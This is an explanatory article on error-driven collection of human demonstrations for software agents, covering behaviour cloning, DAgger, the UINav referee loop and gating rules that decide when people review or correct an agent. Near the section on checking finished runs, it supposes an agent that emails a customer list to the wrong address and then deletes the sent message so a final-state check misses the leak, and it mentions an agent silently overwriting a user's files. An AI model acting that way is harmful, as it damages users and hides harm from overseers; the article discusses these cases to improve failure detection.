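# Error-driven collection of human demonstrations for training software agents

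## Imitation learning, and why agents need labels on their own mistakes

Error-driven collection is a way of gathering human training data for software agents, which are models that carry out tasks in apps, browsers, desktops or code tools by choosing one action after another. Usually, a person performs each task from start to finish, and the agent learns to copy the recording. In error-driven collection, the agent tries the task first, and people supply actions only for the tasks or steps it got wrong. This is a form of imitation learning, in which a model learns from examples of good behaviour instead of from a score. Error-driven collection addresses a weakness of plain imitation, which is that people who do a task well rarely show what to do after a mistake.

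### What an agent sees and does

Suppose someone tells a phone agent to search for running shoes in a shopping app. The agent receives an observation of the screen and chooses an action. The phone performs the action, and the agent receives a new observation. Each observation, together with the action the agent chooses in response, is a step. The whole attempt, from first screen to last action, is a run (many papers call it a trajectory, rollout or episode). This run could have five steps: close a discount popup, clear the word "kettle" left over in the search bar, type "running shoes", press the search key, and stop.

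*UINav* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) uses search as its example of a task that only looks simple. Some search bars show results as the user types, others show them only after the user taps an icon, and some stay hidden until the user finds the icon that opens them. The UINav system, which is built for Android phones, receives a list of the elements on the screen, each with its type, text, position and state. It can click an element, type into it, scroll, go back, wait or open an app. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives its desktop agents a plain screenshot. The agents respond with mouse and keyboard commands, such as clicking at given coordinates or typing text, and can end the task by reporting success or failure. A coding agent's observation is mostly text returned by a command, and its action is the next command.

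None of these observations contains all the relevant information. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides a computer's state into visible and hidden parts, and gives the example of a configuration file that changes while the screenshot stays the same. Most agents therefore choose each action based on the history, meaning the observations and actions so far in the run. UINav is an exception and uses only the current screen.

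### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded run, or part of one, in which a person supplies the actions to imitate. Wang and colleagues built a recorder that runs in the background on the demonstrator's own computer and captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the structured description of screen elements that screen readers use. One task can produce thousands of low-level events. Software merges these, folding mouse movements into the click they lead to and single key presses into a typed string, and pairs each resulting action with the screen just before it. For clicks, the software uses a frame from before the person began moving the mouse, because in the last frame before the click the pointer is already on the target and reveals where to click.

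The resulting collection has 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps, or roughly 420,000 steps, each with a human action attached. *CUA-Suite* (2026) adds about 10,000 demonstrated tasks in 87 applications, with about 55 hours of video, but still describes the scarcity of good demonstration video as the bottleneck for general-purpose agents.

Behaviour cloning is the standard way to learn from such recordings. It is supervised training that copies the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, and it minimises this loss:

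$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{|\tau|} \log \pi_\theta(a_t^{*} \mid h_t, x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\tau$ is one demonstration, and $|\tau|$ is its number of steps. The instruction is $x$, the history up to and including the observation at step $t$ is $h_t$, and $a_t^{*}$ is the action the demonstrator took at that step. The agent $\pi_\theta$ is a function that gives each possible action a probability, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the model. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over demonstrations. If the demonstrator closed the popup and the agent gave that action a probability of 0.9, the step adds about 0.1 to the loss, compared with about 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. Training changes $\theta$ to make the demonstrator's actions more probable.

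Every history $h_t$ in the formula comes from $\mathcal{D}$, so the loss measures the agent only on pages that people visited. An agent can bring the loss close to zero on those pages, and we still wouldn't know how it acts on pages that nobody opened.

### One wrong tap

If the agent taps the small camera icon at the edge of the search bar instead of the bar itself, a photo-search page opens with a shutter button and a request for camera access. People demonstrating a text search don't visit this page, so no recorded step starts there. The agent must still choose an action, based on pages that only partly resemble this one. It might grant access, take a photo, and end up on search results unrelated to its task. Its history then also includes its own wrong actions, which never appear in the demonstrations.

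This gap between the states seen in training and the states the agent's own actions lead to is called covariate shift. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that one mistake leads to unfamiliar observations, which make the next mistake more likely. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the run's length. They also showed the effect in two games. In the first, a person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a simple controller learned to copy the steering from a shrunken image of the game. Training on more of the person's laps did not reduce the controller's falls. The laps were nearly all alike, and a driver who keeps to the middle of the road doesn't show how to get back from the edge. In the second, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning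 program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The agent trained to copy it often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position from which it had never seen the expert jump.

Those controllers were linear models, but evidence from current agents suggests that large pre-trained models also have trouble on unfamiliar pages. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, studied two coding agents that had learned by behaviour cloning from a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 50 times on ten programming problems, turned the history at every turn into a vector, and measured how far the students' vectors were from the teacher's. The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then kept rising. Random subsets of the teacher's own runs stayed close together throughout.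 Distance alone does not prove that the students acted badly, since a different route can also be good.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, came closer to answering that question. They let a student agent run on 100 programming tasks and measured how far its action probabilities differed from those of its teacher, again a stronger model, in the situations the student had reached. As the student was trained on more teacher runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 but then rose to about 0.126, so beyond some point more teacher runs made the student worse at imitating the teacher in those situations.

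In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how errors affect task completion by agents trained on human demonstrations. They collected failed runs, replayed each past its faulty action, and then let an agent take over. OpenCUA-32B, which learned from the demonstrations of Wang and colleagues, completed 37.2% of the tasks when it took over one step after the error, 28.6% after three steps and 25.9% after five. It completed 45.5% at "depth 0", but the paper defines depth 0 both as the moment right after the error and as a run with no error yet. The decline from one step to five holds under either definition.

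Demonstrators also make mistakes, so ordinary recordings can include recoveries, which is partly why Wang and colleagues kept imperfect demonstrations. But Bu and colleagues found that human mistakes are mostly the wrong ones to learn from. Errors in human recordings tend to be small and immediately visible, such as a misplaced click, whereas agents often misjudge the plan or their own progress, and the effects may not show until several steps later. Bu and colleagues compared training sets of 100,000 steps. An agent trained on human steps alone completed 15.3% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard desktop benchmark. Replacing a tenth of the steps with ones in which people dealt with human errors raised that to 16.1%, and replacing the same tenth with recoveries from agents' errors raised it to 18.8%. The recoveries from agents' errors were produced by models rather than people, and the errors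 came from three agents other than the one being trained. The experiment therefore supports training on agents' mistakes in general, but only indirectly supports training on the learner's own.

Missing data may not be the whole problem. Bang and colleagues found that current agents left in a faulty state rarely recover on their own, but succeeded more than ten times as often when explicitly told to restore a given earlier state, so they already had some of the skill and weren't using it. However, *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) reports that failures cluster in the early steps of a run and fall into recurring patterns: stopping before the task is done, repeating an action that has no effect, looking for menus that do not exist, and opening the wrong dialog. That regularity is encouraging for anyone who plans to collect corrections. If an agent mistakenly taps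 the camera icon in every third shopping app, a few good labels on that mistake could fix many runs.

### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), which collects labels in the states the learner itself visits. A label here is the action an expert supplies for one recorded state. In the loop below, $\pi^{*}$ is the expert and $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the learner in round $i$.

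1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any initial learner.
2. In round $i$, form the mixture $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^{*} + (1-\beta_i)\hat{\pi}_i$. At each step the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner acts otherwise.
3. Run this mixture on the task and record every state $s$ that it visits.
4. Ask the expert for the right action $\pi^{*}(s)$ in each of those states, whoever acted there.
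5. Add all the new pairs $(s, \pi^{*}(s))$ to $\mathcal{D}$ and train the next learner on everything collected so far.
6. After $N$ rounds, keep the learner that performs best in validation.

The usual choice is $\beta_1 = 1$, which makes the first round an ordinary set of demonstrations. The expert's share then shrinks gradually or drops straight to zero. The expert is mixed in because a weak early learner reaches states that a better one never will, and labels on those states are wasted. In the Mario game, halving the expert's share each round gave a slightly higher average distance (3,030) than dropping it to zero after the first round (2,980).

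In the shopping app, the first round would teach the agent the normal route. In the second, the agent would tap the camera icon, and the expert would label the viewfinder page with "go back". From the third round on, that page would be part of the training data. Such labels made a large difference in the kart experiment, where each round added one lap, about 1,000 data points. After five rounds the DAgger controller almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. The cloned controller kept falling off with the same amount of data, so the improvement came from which situations were labeled.

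DAgger moves the labels to the learner's states but does not reduce their number. It requires one at every state, including those where the learner was already right. Twenty rounds of the kart game required about 20,000 steering values. In their version for coding agents, Li, Qiang and colleagues likewise query the teacher at every visited state, even when the computer executes the student's action. This takes computing time if the teacher is a model and working hours if it is a person. If an agent makes 100 runs of ten steps and errs in 50 of the 1,000 steps, the other 950 labels mostly repeat what it would have done without them.

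### Asking only where the agent errs

Error-driven collection adds to DAgger the idea of asking for human actions only where the agent fails. Li, Hsu and colleagues, who credit DAgger as their inspiration, apply this idea to whole tasks. They use a second model to flag failed runs, and people demonstrate only those tasks. Other teams apply it to single steps. According to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), annotators replay a failed run, find the earliest step that put it off course (the "first key error"), and record the right action with a reason. Such a label is called a correction because it gives the right action for a state in which the agent chose a wrong one.

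The two designs label different states, and neither necessarily labels the photo page that the agent opened by mistake. A fresh demonstration of the shoe search may go straight to the search bar. A correction of the first key error labels the screen where the agent tapped the camera icon, so it teaches the agent to avoid the photo page but not how to leave it. Xiaomi's team therefore also produces recovery runs, by keeping the wrong step in the history and continuing from the faulty state. *SecAgent* (2026) instead discards every step after the first error. DAgger requires a label on every state the learner visits, so developers who drop that requirement have to decide which states can go without one.

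### Labels, human time and missed failures

A reduction in the number of labels is easy to count, but it can overstate the reduction in work. SecAgent's annotators start at the first step of a run and check each action until they reach an error or the end. If a twelve-step run goes wrong at step nine, they correct one action, but they have inspected nine and drawn a box around the target of every correct click. Their time includes watching the run, switching attention, and finding the error, as well as correcting it.

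Finding an error can take more work than correcting it. For *CUADebug* (2026), six trained researchers first confirmed how a run had failed, then traced the failure back to the earliest step responsible. They recorded evidence, a correction and their confidence, and discussed cases on which two of them disagreed. They were building a reference set for research, so everyday annotation can be quicker, but annotators still have to trace the failure back. A person who demonstrates a task from scratch doesn't have to do this, and for a short task the full demonstration may take less time than a single correction.

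Missed failures are failed runs or wrong steps that never reach a person. Every error-driven method needs a gate, meaning the rule, model or person that decides when to ask a human to look or act. Suppose the shopping agent finds the right shoes but puts the wrong size in the basket and ends on an ordinary confirmation page. A gate that checks only the last screen will pass the run. Bang and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an agent tidies a folder as asked but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. Nobody reviews or labels such a run, so the method appears to save labels and human time while the agent goes on making the mistake. A gate that flagged nothing would bring both to zero. A stricter gate finds more failures, but it also sends people more sound runs to check, and the time spent on those yields no corrections.

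## UINav, a complete error-driven collection loop

UINav, a system that Li and colleagues at Google described in 2023, implements every stage of error-driven collection, from the first demonstration to the last round of retraining. They call the method error-driven demonstration collection. UINav's agent has about 320,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the vision-language models that operate phones today. The collection loop is still a good introduction to the method because each part is separate and does one job.

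### Once round the loop

Suppose a developer wants an agent that can search in YouTube. The work goes like this:

1. A person demonstrates the task a few times on a phone or an emulator (software that imitates a phone), using a program that records each action.
2. The developer trains two models on these demonstrations. One is the agent. The other is the referee, which judges whether a run has succeeded.
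3. The agent attempts the task from a randomised starting state.
4. The referee classifies the state of the run at each step. If the run fails, the software saves it with all its parameters.
5. The demonstrator receives the failed cases and shows how to do the task in each of them.
6. The developer adds the new demonstrations to the old ones, retrains, and returns to the third step. The loop stops when a round of runs turns up no errors.

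Before each run, the software randomly changes the pixel density, font size and screen orientation, then taps a random number of randomly chosen elements. In one YouTube run, the agent had to press the back button to dismiss an advertisement, close an install page for the audiobook app Audible, and erase the word "something" from the search bar before it could start the search. Someone who searched from a freshly opened app would have recorded none of those steps.

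The random starts therefore partly play the role of the learner's own mistakes in DAgger, since they take both the person and the agent to screens that a tidy demonstration would miss. They also make the results harder to interpret, because a UINav agent that handles popups well could have learned this from demonstrations of tasks it had failed or from the random starts.

If the agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs and the referee judges all 100 correctly, the demonstrator has ten failures to address. But a new demonstration of a failed task also covers steps the agent would have got right.

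### The referee

The loop can work without a referee, as long as something else detects the failures. Wei Li, UINav's first author, had already built such a version in *Learning UI Navigation through Demonstrations composed of Macro Actions* (2021). A reward signal from the test environment or a human rater showed whether each run had succeeded. The demonstrator then reproduced the failed cases, and the system kept only demonstrations that differed from the agent's own behaviour. This kept the training set small but saved no human time, because the person had already done the demonstration. After tens of rounds, the agent succeeded on 98.7% of search tasks. The referee automates the check for success, so nobody has to watch the runs or write a separate check for every task.

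UINav also needs the referee to end its runs, because its agent has no action for declaring a task finished. For example, when the task is to turn off the notification dot on an app icon, the agent taps the label beside the switch if the switch is on. If the switch is already off, the agent chooses "wait", and the run continues until the referee ends it. The agent in *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026), which operates live iPhone apps, decides for itself that a task is finished and chooses an action called TASK_COMPLETE. A separate referee checks the agent's judgement, although a referee trained on the same demonstrations may make the same mistakes.

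At step $t$, the referee receives the elements on the screen, $E_t$, the instruction, $x$, the previous action, $a_{t-1}$, and the outcome of that action, $r_{t-1}$. It combines them in three stages:

$$q_t = [x;\ a_{t-1};\ r_{t-1}], \qquad c_t = \mathrm{Attention}(q_t, E_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{GRU}(c_t, m_{t-1})$$

The first stage joins the instruction and the last action into a query, $q_t$. The second uses attention to summarize the screen as $c_t$, weighting each screen element by its relevance to the query. The third is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that merges this summary with $m_{t-1}$, its memory from the previous step. The referee bases its verdict on the result. The referee could in principle infer the last action by comparing screens, but Li and colleagues supply the action directly so that it does not have to learn to do so.

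The referee needs such a memory more than the agent, which has none. After the agent sends an email, the app may return to the inbox it showed at the start, so the referee can't determine from that screen alone whether the email was sent.

There are four possible verdicts. "Successful" means the agent has completed the task, and "pending" means the run should continue. "Failed" means the run has gone wrong or reached the maximum number of steps. "Infeasible" means no agent could carry out the task as given, for example because the instruction is poorly defined.

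An agent that keeps tapping an unresponsive button will reach the step limit, so detecting the failure requires no judgement. Failures are harder to detect when a run ends on a plausible but wrong page, such as an order for shoes in the wrong size. If the referee marks such runs as successful, the loop can end early, because the developer stops when no errors appear.

Li and colleagues also tested the referee on MoTIF, a public dataset of recorded phone tasks, each labelled by whether the task was feasible. They counted the referee's "successful" and "pending" verdicts as feasible and its other two verdicts as infeasible. The referee's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that get flagged, was 80.9%, against 63.5% for an earlier system designed specifically to predict feasibility. This test is only partly relevant to the loop, because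 recognising that an app can't do what the user wants is a different skill from noticing that an agent has failed at a task the app can do.

### Other ways of saving demonstrations

UINav also uses three techniques that reduce the number of demonstrations without looking at the agent's errors at all.

The first is the macro action, a small program that the agent triggers as if it were a single action. For example, when the agent chooses the action for entering text, the program taps the field, waits for the blinking cursor, types the text and, if required, presses Enter. The program checks the state of the phone as it runs and finishes when the screen has settled or a time limit has passed. The agent isn't given the screens in between. Macro actions reduce the number of decisions people have to demonstrate and the number of places where the agent can make a mistake.

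Macro actions also let the agent work without memory. If tapping, waiting and typing were separate actions, the agent would need to keep track of which it had completed. Because UINav combines them into one macro action, its agent can learn from single screenshots, which are easier to collect than long sequences.

That works as long as the current screen contains everything the agent needs. In one example, the task is to send a WhatsApp message to Jerry. If the open conversation is with Tom, the agent goes back, and if it is with Jerry, the agent types the message. The agent doesn't need memory because the title bar shows the recipient's name. An agent that had to read a price in one app and enter it in another would fail, because the price would no longer be on the screen. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that a well-designed app usually shows what a person needs on the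 current screen.

The second technique, demonstration augmentation, copies the recorded screens and varies details that are irrelevant to the task, while keeping the demonstrator's action as the right answer. The agent can then learn from one recording to use the search bar and ignore the advertisement below it. Without augmentation, a person might have to demonstrate the same search with several advertisements before the agent learned to ignore them.

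The third, utterance masking, applies a similar idea to the instruction, or "utterance". It hides specific words so that the model learns the general form of a request instead of memorising the wording. With the search phrase masked, a demonstration of searching for running shoes can also teach the agent to search for a kettle.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of augmentation and masking on MoTIF. They gave the agent low-level instructions, which spell out the individual steps, and counted a task as correct only if the agent's action matched the recording at every step.

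| Version of UINav | New tasks in familiar apps | Familiar tasks in new apps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 37.9% | 36.8% |
| Augmentation | 39.4% | 39.7% |
| Augmentation and masking | 68.3% | 59.6% |

The best of three earlier systems, Seq2Act, scored 32.4% and 28.3%. Augmentation added one to three percentage points to UINav's scores, while masking added about 29 points on new tasks and 20 on new apps. Masking may have helped so much partly because low-level instructions often name the button to press, so most of the task is matching words to buttons, which the agent can learn.

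All three versions learned from a fixed set of recordings, so error-driven collection did not contribute to these gains. This is the paper's most controlled evidence on learning more from each demonstration, and the largest improvement came from changing how the model processes instructions.

### The effort study

The loop can't be tested on a fixed dataset because it needs a live agent that can fail. Li and colleagues therefore used the loop to build agents for 43 tasks across 128 Android apps and websites, including Gmail, Amazon and Airbnb. They aimed for near-perfect success rates and collected 3,661 demonstrations. The search task, which had to work in more than 100 apps and websites, took over 1,700 demonstrations. The other tasks took between 10 and 106 each, with an average of 32.7.

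These figures don't quite add up. At the stated average, the 42 tasks other than search account for about 1,370 demonstrations, which leaves roughly 2,290 for search. That is technically "over 1,700", but if search took close to 1,700, about 590 demonstrations are unaccounted for. The total may mistakenly include the 596 samples the researchers later collected for testing, but this is a guess, and the researchers present the total as training data.

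Ten demonstrations took less than ten minutes to collect. At that rate, all 3,661 would have taken about 60 hours at most. This estimate excludes the rest of the loop, such as waiting for the models to retrain.

On the 596 test samples, the agent reached a task accuracy of 90.6% and a step accuracy of 95.8%. The samples came from the same set of tasks but had new random starting states, so these accuracies measure how well the agent handled variation within tasks it had already learned. The MoTIF results, which are much lower, better indicate how well it handles unfamiliar tasks and apps.

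If mistakes were independent and each step had a 95.8% chance of being right, the chance of completing $n$ steps without a mistake would be $0.958^n$. This matches the 90.6% task accuracy when $n$ is about 2.3, but falls to 65% at ten steps. Either most of the tasks needed very few decisions, which macro actions would help to explain, or the mistakes were concentrated in a small number of difficult runs. In either case, the result would not carry over directly to the longer desktop tasks that current agents attempt.

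The 90.6% success rate also depends on how the researchers scored the test. If they used the same rule as on MoTIF, an agent would fail the whole task for closing a popup with the back button when the demonstrator had tapped the "X", so the real success rate could be higher. But that rule would also leave covariate shift out of the test, because it scores the agent only on screens that a person visited.

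The referee was 99.5% accurate overall, but it may have missed a larger share of the agent's failures. At a task accuracy of 90.6%, the agent got about 56 of the 596 samples wrong. If the referee's figure counts whole runs, the referee gave about three wrong verdicts. If all three were missed failures, it let through about 5% of the agent's failures, ten times its overall error rate. If the figure counts individual steps, it is even less informative, because the right verdict for most steps is "pending".

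The study's biggest gap is that it has no comparison group. To measure what error-driven collection contributed, the researchers needed a second set of agents trained on the same number of demonstrations, from the same kind of random starts, but chosen without regard to the agent's errors. Both groups also needed the same augmentation, masking and macro actions. The study shows that people can build accurate agents with the loop, but not that the loop needs fewer demonstrations than ordinary collection.

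The totals also don't show how few demonstrations would have been enough. Li and colleagues say they probably collected more than they needed, because adding a batch was less work than finding out whether a particular demonstration helped. This is a sensible way to build a product, but it makes 3,661 a poor estimate of how many demonstrations the method requires.

A separate experiment measured how accuracy grew with the number of demonstrations. The researchers took the ten tasks with the most data and trained one agent on all ten and a separate agent on each. The shared agent reached 51% accuracy with one demonstration, which the researchers attribute to transfer between tasks. With 40 demonstrations, both kinds of agent averaged above 80%. The paper's headline figure for small amounts of data is 70% accuracy with ten demonstrations.

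Later demonstrations therefore added less than early ones, as one would expect if many of them repeated what the agent had already learned. Choosing demonstrations carefully could help most in this situation, but the experiment varied the number of demonstrations and did not compare ways of choosing them.

The paper also includes an informal user study in which a few software engineers who had never used UINav built agents from scratch. They spent 10 to 20 minutes collecting data for each task, and all of them said their agents worked perfectly. The study relied on the engineers' own judgement, but it suggests that people can learn to use the loop quickly.

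### From UINav to current agents

Li and colleagues kept UINav small so that its agents could run on the phone itself, partly to help people who can't easily operate a touchscreen. The agent takes up 1.3 megabytes and the referee, with 430,000 parameters, takes up 1.8. Both run in a couple of milliseconds on a high-end phone of the time. The model that turns text into numbers takes up 17.6 megabytes and accounts for most of the computing time.

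Several of the same researchers then turned to large language models. In *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, they released 15,283 demonstrations of everyday tasks in Android apps and used them to study how much fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) could improve agents built on these models. They started from the observation that even these much larger models performed relatively poorly at operating apps unless they had learned from human demonstrations.

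*UI-Mate* (2026) describes a desktop agent that uses a demonstration as a guide while it works, which requires no retraining. Software divides the recording into subtasks, each with a goal and a way to check that it is complete. The agent receives this outline without the original click positions, so it has to find the right buttons on the live screen. A developer could use a demonstration of a task the agent had failed as soon as someone recorded it, whereas UINav's agent learns nothing from a new demonstration until the next round of training.

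The shift to agents with memory also means corrections need more information. A correction for UINav needs only one screen and the right action. The iPhone agent in *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* reads a running summary of its past actions and the current screenshot, so the right action on the same screen can depend on what came before. A correction for such an agent has to record how it reached the screen as well as what it should have done there.

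## Choosing which runs and steps a person sees

People can correct only the errors that reach them, so the gate determines both how much work they do and which mistakes the agent keeps making. Most gates fit one template. They take a state $s$ and return 1 to ask a person or 0 to let the agent continue:

$$g(s) = \mathbb{1}[\,u(s) > \lambda\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The function $u(s)$ is some measure of trouble, such as the agent's uncertainty about its next action, and $\lambda$ is the threshold.

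Suppose an agent errs in 50 of 1,000 steps. With a low threshold, the gate might flag 250 steps and catch 45 of the errors. The other 205 flagged steps are false alarms, which a person checks unnecessarily. With a higher threshold, it might flag 40 steps and catch 25 errors, which leaves only 15 false alarms but misses 25 errors. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, a developer needs a $u(s)$ that more reliably ranks errors above sound steps. If a gate measures confidence instead of doubt, raising the threshold sends people more steps.

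### A person watches

The simplest measure of trouble is human judgement. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, had a driver supervise a learning car and take over whenever it seemed unsafe:

$$g(s) = \mathbb{1}[\,s \notin \mathcal{P}\,]$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the set of states the driver considers safe, so the driver's own judgment sets the threshold for taking over. The driver keeps control until the car is safe again, and only the driver's actions during the takeover enter the training data. Kelly and colleagues wanted these uninterrupted stretches of human control because people steer badly when the car doesn't respond to them, as happens in DAgger whenever the learner is in control.

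Kelly and colleagues trained a first controller on 10,000 human actions, then compared three ways of adding about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, the behaviour-cloning controller left the road six times and collided once. The DAgger controller did each once, and the HG-DAgger controller did neither. They caution that they had too little data from the real car to draw statistical conclusions.

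Human gating reduces the number of labels needed, but somebody still has to watch every run. That person must also recognise danger and react in time, and a software agent can press "Pay now" before they have read the page. Some software agents use human gating anyway. According to *VeriOS* (2025), CowPilot relies on manual judgement to determine when a person should step in.

### The agent asks when in doubt

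Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, let the agent pause and request an action under this rule:

$$g(s) = \mathbb{1}[\,c(s) \le \tau_{\text{conf}} \ \text{ or } \ d(s) \ge \tau_{\text{dist}}\,]$$

Here $c(s)$ is the agent's confidence in its chosen action, and $d(s)$ is the distance from the current state to the most similar demonstrated one. The rule uses both because an agent can be confident in a state unlike any it has seen, such as one in an empty region surrounded by familiar data. Low confidence instead identifies cases where similar-looking states had different correct actions.

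Chernova and Veloso set $\tau_{\text{dist}}$ to three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations. For $\tau_{\text{conf}}$, they held back some demonstrations, had the agent classify them, and averaged its confidence on the ones it got wrong. They calculated a separate value for each decision boundary because a single value was too strict in some regions and too loose in others.

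Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, instead measured doubt as disagreement. They trained several networks on the same data and compared their actions. The networks tend to agree on states close to the training data and to drift apart elsewhere. The rule is

$$g(s) = \mathbb{1}[\,\sigma^2(s) > \chi \ \text{ or } \ \lVert \bar{a}(s) - a^{*}(s) \rVert^2 > \tau\,]$$

where $\sigma^2(s)$ is the variance of the networks' actions, $\bar{a}(s)$ is their average and $a^{*}(s)$ is the expert's action. The second condition can't be evaluated without the expert's action. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which builds on this method, accordingly describes an expert who supplies an action at every step. The full rule therefore stops the learner from taking bad actions but does not save labels.

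To save labels, a developer would have to use the doubt condition alone. Menda and colleagues tested each condition separately on a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot, with programs as experts. In the running task, the doubt condition produced better learners for the same loss of performance during training. In the pendulum task, the other condition let the learner act in dangerous states where it happened to agree with the expert.

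Kelly and colleagues provided a way to choose $\chi$, which Menda and colleagues had not. They recorded the learner's doubt each time the driver took over, and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the trained learner had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in states where its doubt was above the threshold as when it started in states where it was below. They used the threshold only to assess the finished controller, but the result suggests that a short period of human supervision could calibrate an automatic gate.

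### Predicting a departure from the expert

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict whether the learner was about to depart from the expert. Their method is called SafeDAgger. During training, a state counts as unsafe if $\lVert \pi(s) - \pi^{*}(s) \rVert^2 > \tau$, where $\pi(s)$ is the learner's action and $\pi^{*}(s)$ is the expert's. The network's output $f(s)$ estimates the probability that a new state is unsafe, without consulting the expert, and the gate is

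$$g(s) = \mathbb{1}[\,f(s) \ge 0.5\,]$$

Zhang and Cho set $\tau$ to 0.0025, which classified about a fifth of the initial training examples as unsafe. They tested the method in a racing simulator with a rule-based controller as the expert. Over three rounds, the SafeDAgger learner received 70,000 new labelled states that the gate had flagged. The DAgger learner received the same number, drawn at random from up to 390,000 per round. The SafeDAgger learner improved much faster than the DAgger learner and drove the test tracks perfectly after the third round.

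This comes close to comparing equal numbers of labels chosen in different ways, which UINav's effort study did not do. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of selection, because under SafeDAgger the expert also took over in unsafe states, so the two learners visited different states.

This measure of how far an agent's action departs from the demonstrator's is hard to transfer to software. Nearby steering angles have nearly the same effect, but two clicks ten pixels apart may hit the same button or different ones. A gate that treats any difference from the demonstrator as an error will also raise false alarms when two actions work equally well. For a software agent, the second network would need to predict whether an action has the wrong effect.

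### Checking the finished run

A developer can also let the agent finish and check the result, with a program such as a software test or with a judging model like the UINav referee:

$$g(\text{run}) = \mathbb{1}[\,J(x, s_T) < \kappa\,]$$

$J$ scores the final state $s_T$ against the instruction $x$. A program usually returns 0 or 1, while a judging model may return a score in between. With such intermediate scores, raising the threshold $\kappa$ sends more runs to people. A gate based on the final state never interrupts anyone, so people can work through the failures in batches. But it acts only after the agent has made its mistakes, and it doesn't identify which step caused a failure.

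The check can also miss harm done on the way to a correct result. Because $J$ depends only on the final state, any two runs that end in the same state get the same verdict. Suppose an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, deletes the message from the sent folder, and then completes its task. The final screen won't show the leak. Other harm leaves a trace where the check doesn't look, as with the overwritten files in Bang and colleagues' folder-tidying example. A judging model given every step is more likely to detect the harm, but it has more input to process, and the harmful step may look routine.

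### Requests and corrections compared

Chernova and Veloso compared five ways of choosing demonstrations in a simulated driving task. The agent's car moved faster than the surrounding traffic, and at each decision it could stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. A demonstration was one action that the teacher supplied in one state. All five methods started from the same 300 demonstrations, and the totals below include them.

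| How the demonstrations were chosen | Demonstrations | Time spent in collisions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher anticipates what the agent needs | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Agent asks, one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Agent asks, several adjusted thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrects mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Agent asks and teacher corrects | 703 | 0% |

The agent that used adjusted thresholds to request demonstrations needed the fewest, but it was still colliding with other cars when it stopped requesting them. In these collisions, it typically merged too close to another car and touched its bumper. Its confidence in those decisions was high, so the gate did not flag them.

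The way the thresholds were set makes some missed errors unavoidable. If the agent's wrong answers on the held-back demonstrations had confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the threshold would be 0.7, and an error at 0.8 would still pass. Raising the threshold above 0.8 would catch that error, but it would also flag every correct decision with confidence below the new threshold.

More generally, confidence reflects how well an action fits the pattern the agent has learned, and that pattern may be wrong. Suppose the magnifying glass was the rightmost icon in every app that people demonstrated. An agent could learn to search by tapping the rightmost icon, and then tap a camera icon with high confidence in a new app because it is furthest right. An ensemble might not help, because networks trained on the same recordings can learn the same shortcut and agree on the wrong tap. Catching the error requires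 another source of information, such as a person watching or a check of the result.

Corrections alone needed 547 demonstrations to reach 0% collisions, 156 fewer than the combined method. But the teacher had to watch constantly, with the simulator slowed from five frames per second to two. The agent also had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 under the combined method. Simulated collisions do no harm, but a software agent making equivalent mistakes might send emails or delete files.

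Under the combined method, most requests came early, when almost everything was unfamiliar. Requests later became rare, and corrections made up 73% of the last 100 demonstrations. A team with limited time might therefore rely on the gate at first and watch closely only toward the end of training. The only teacher was one of the authors, so small differences, such as 504 versus 547, might not hold for other teachers.

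### Fewer and longer interruptions

Counting demonstrations ignores the cost of being interrupted. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, defined the burden on the teacher as

$$B = L \cdot C + D$$

where $C$ is the number of context switches (handovers in either direction), $D$ is the number of actions the teacher performs, and $L$ is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost $20L + 20$. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost $4L + 20$. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40 for the same number of labels.

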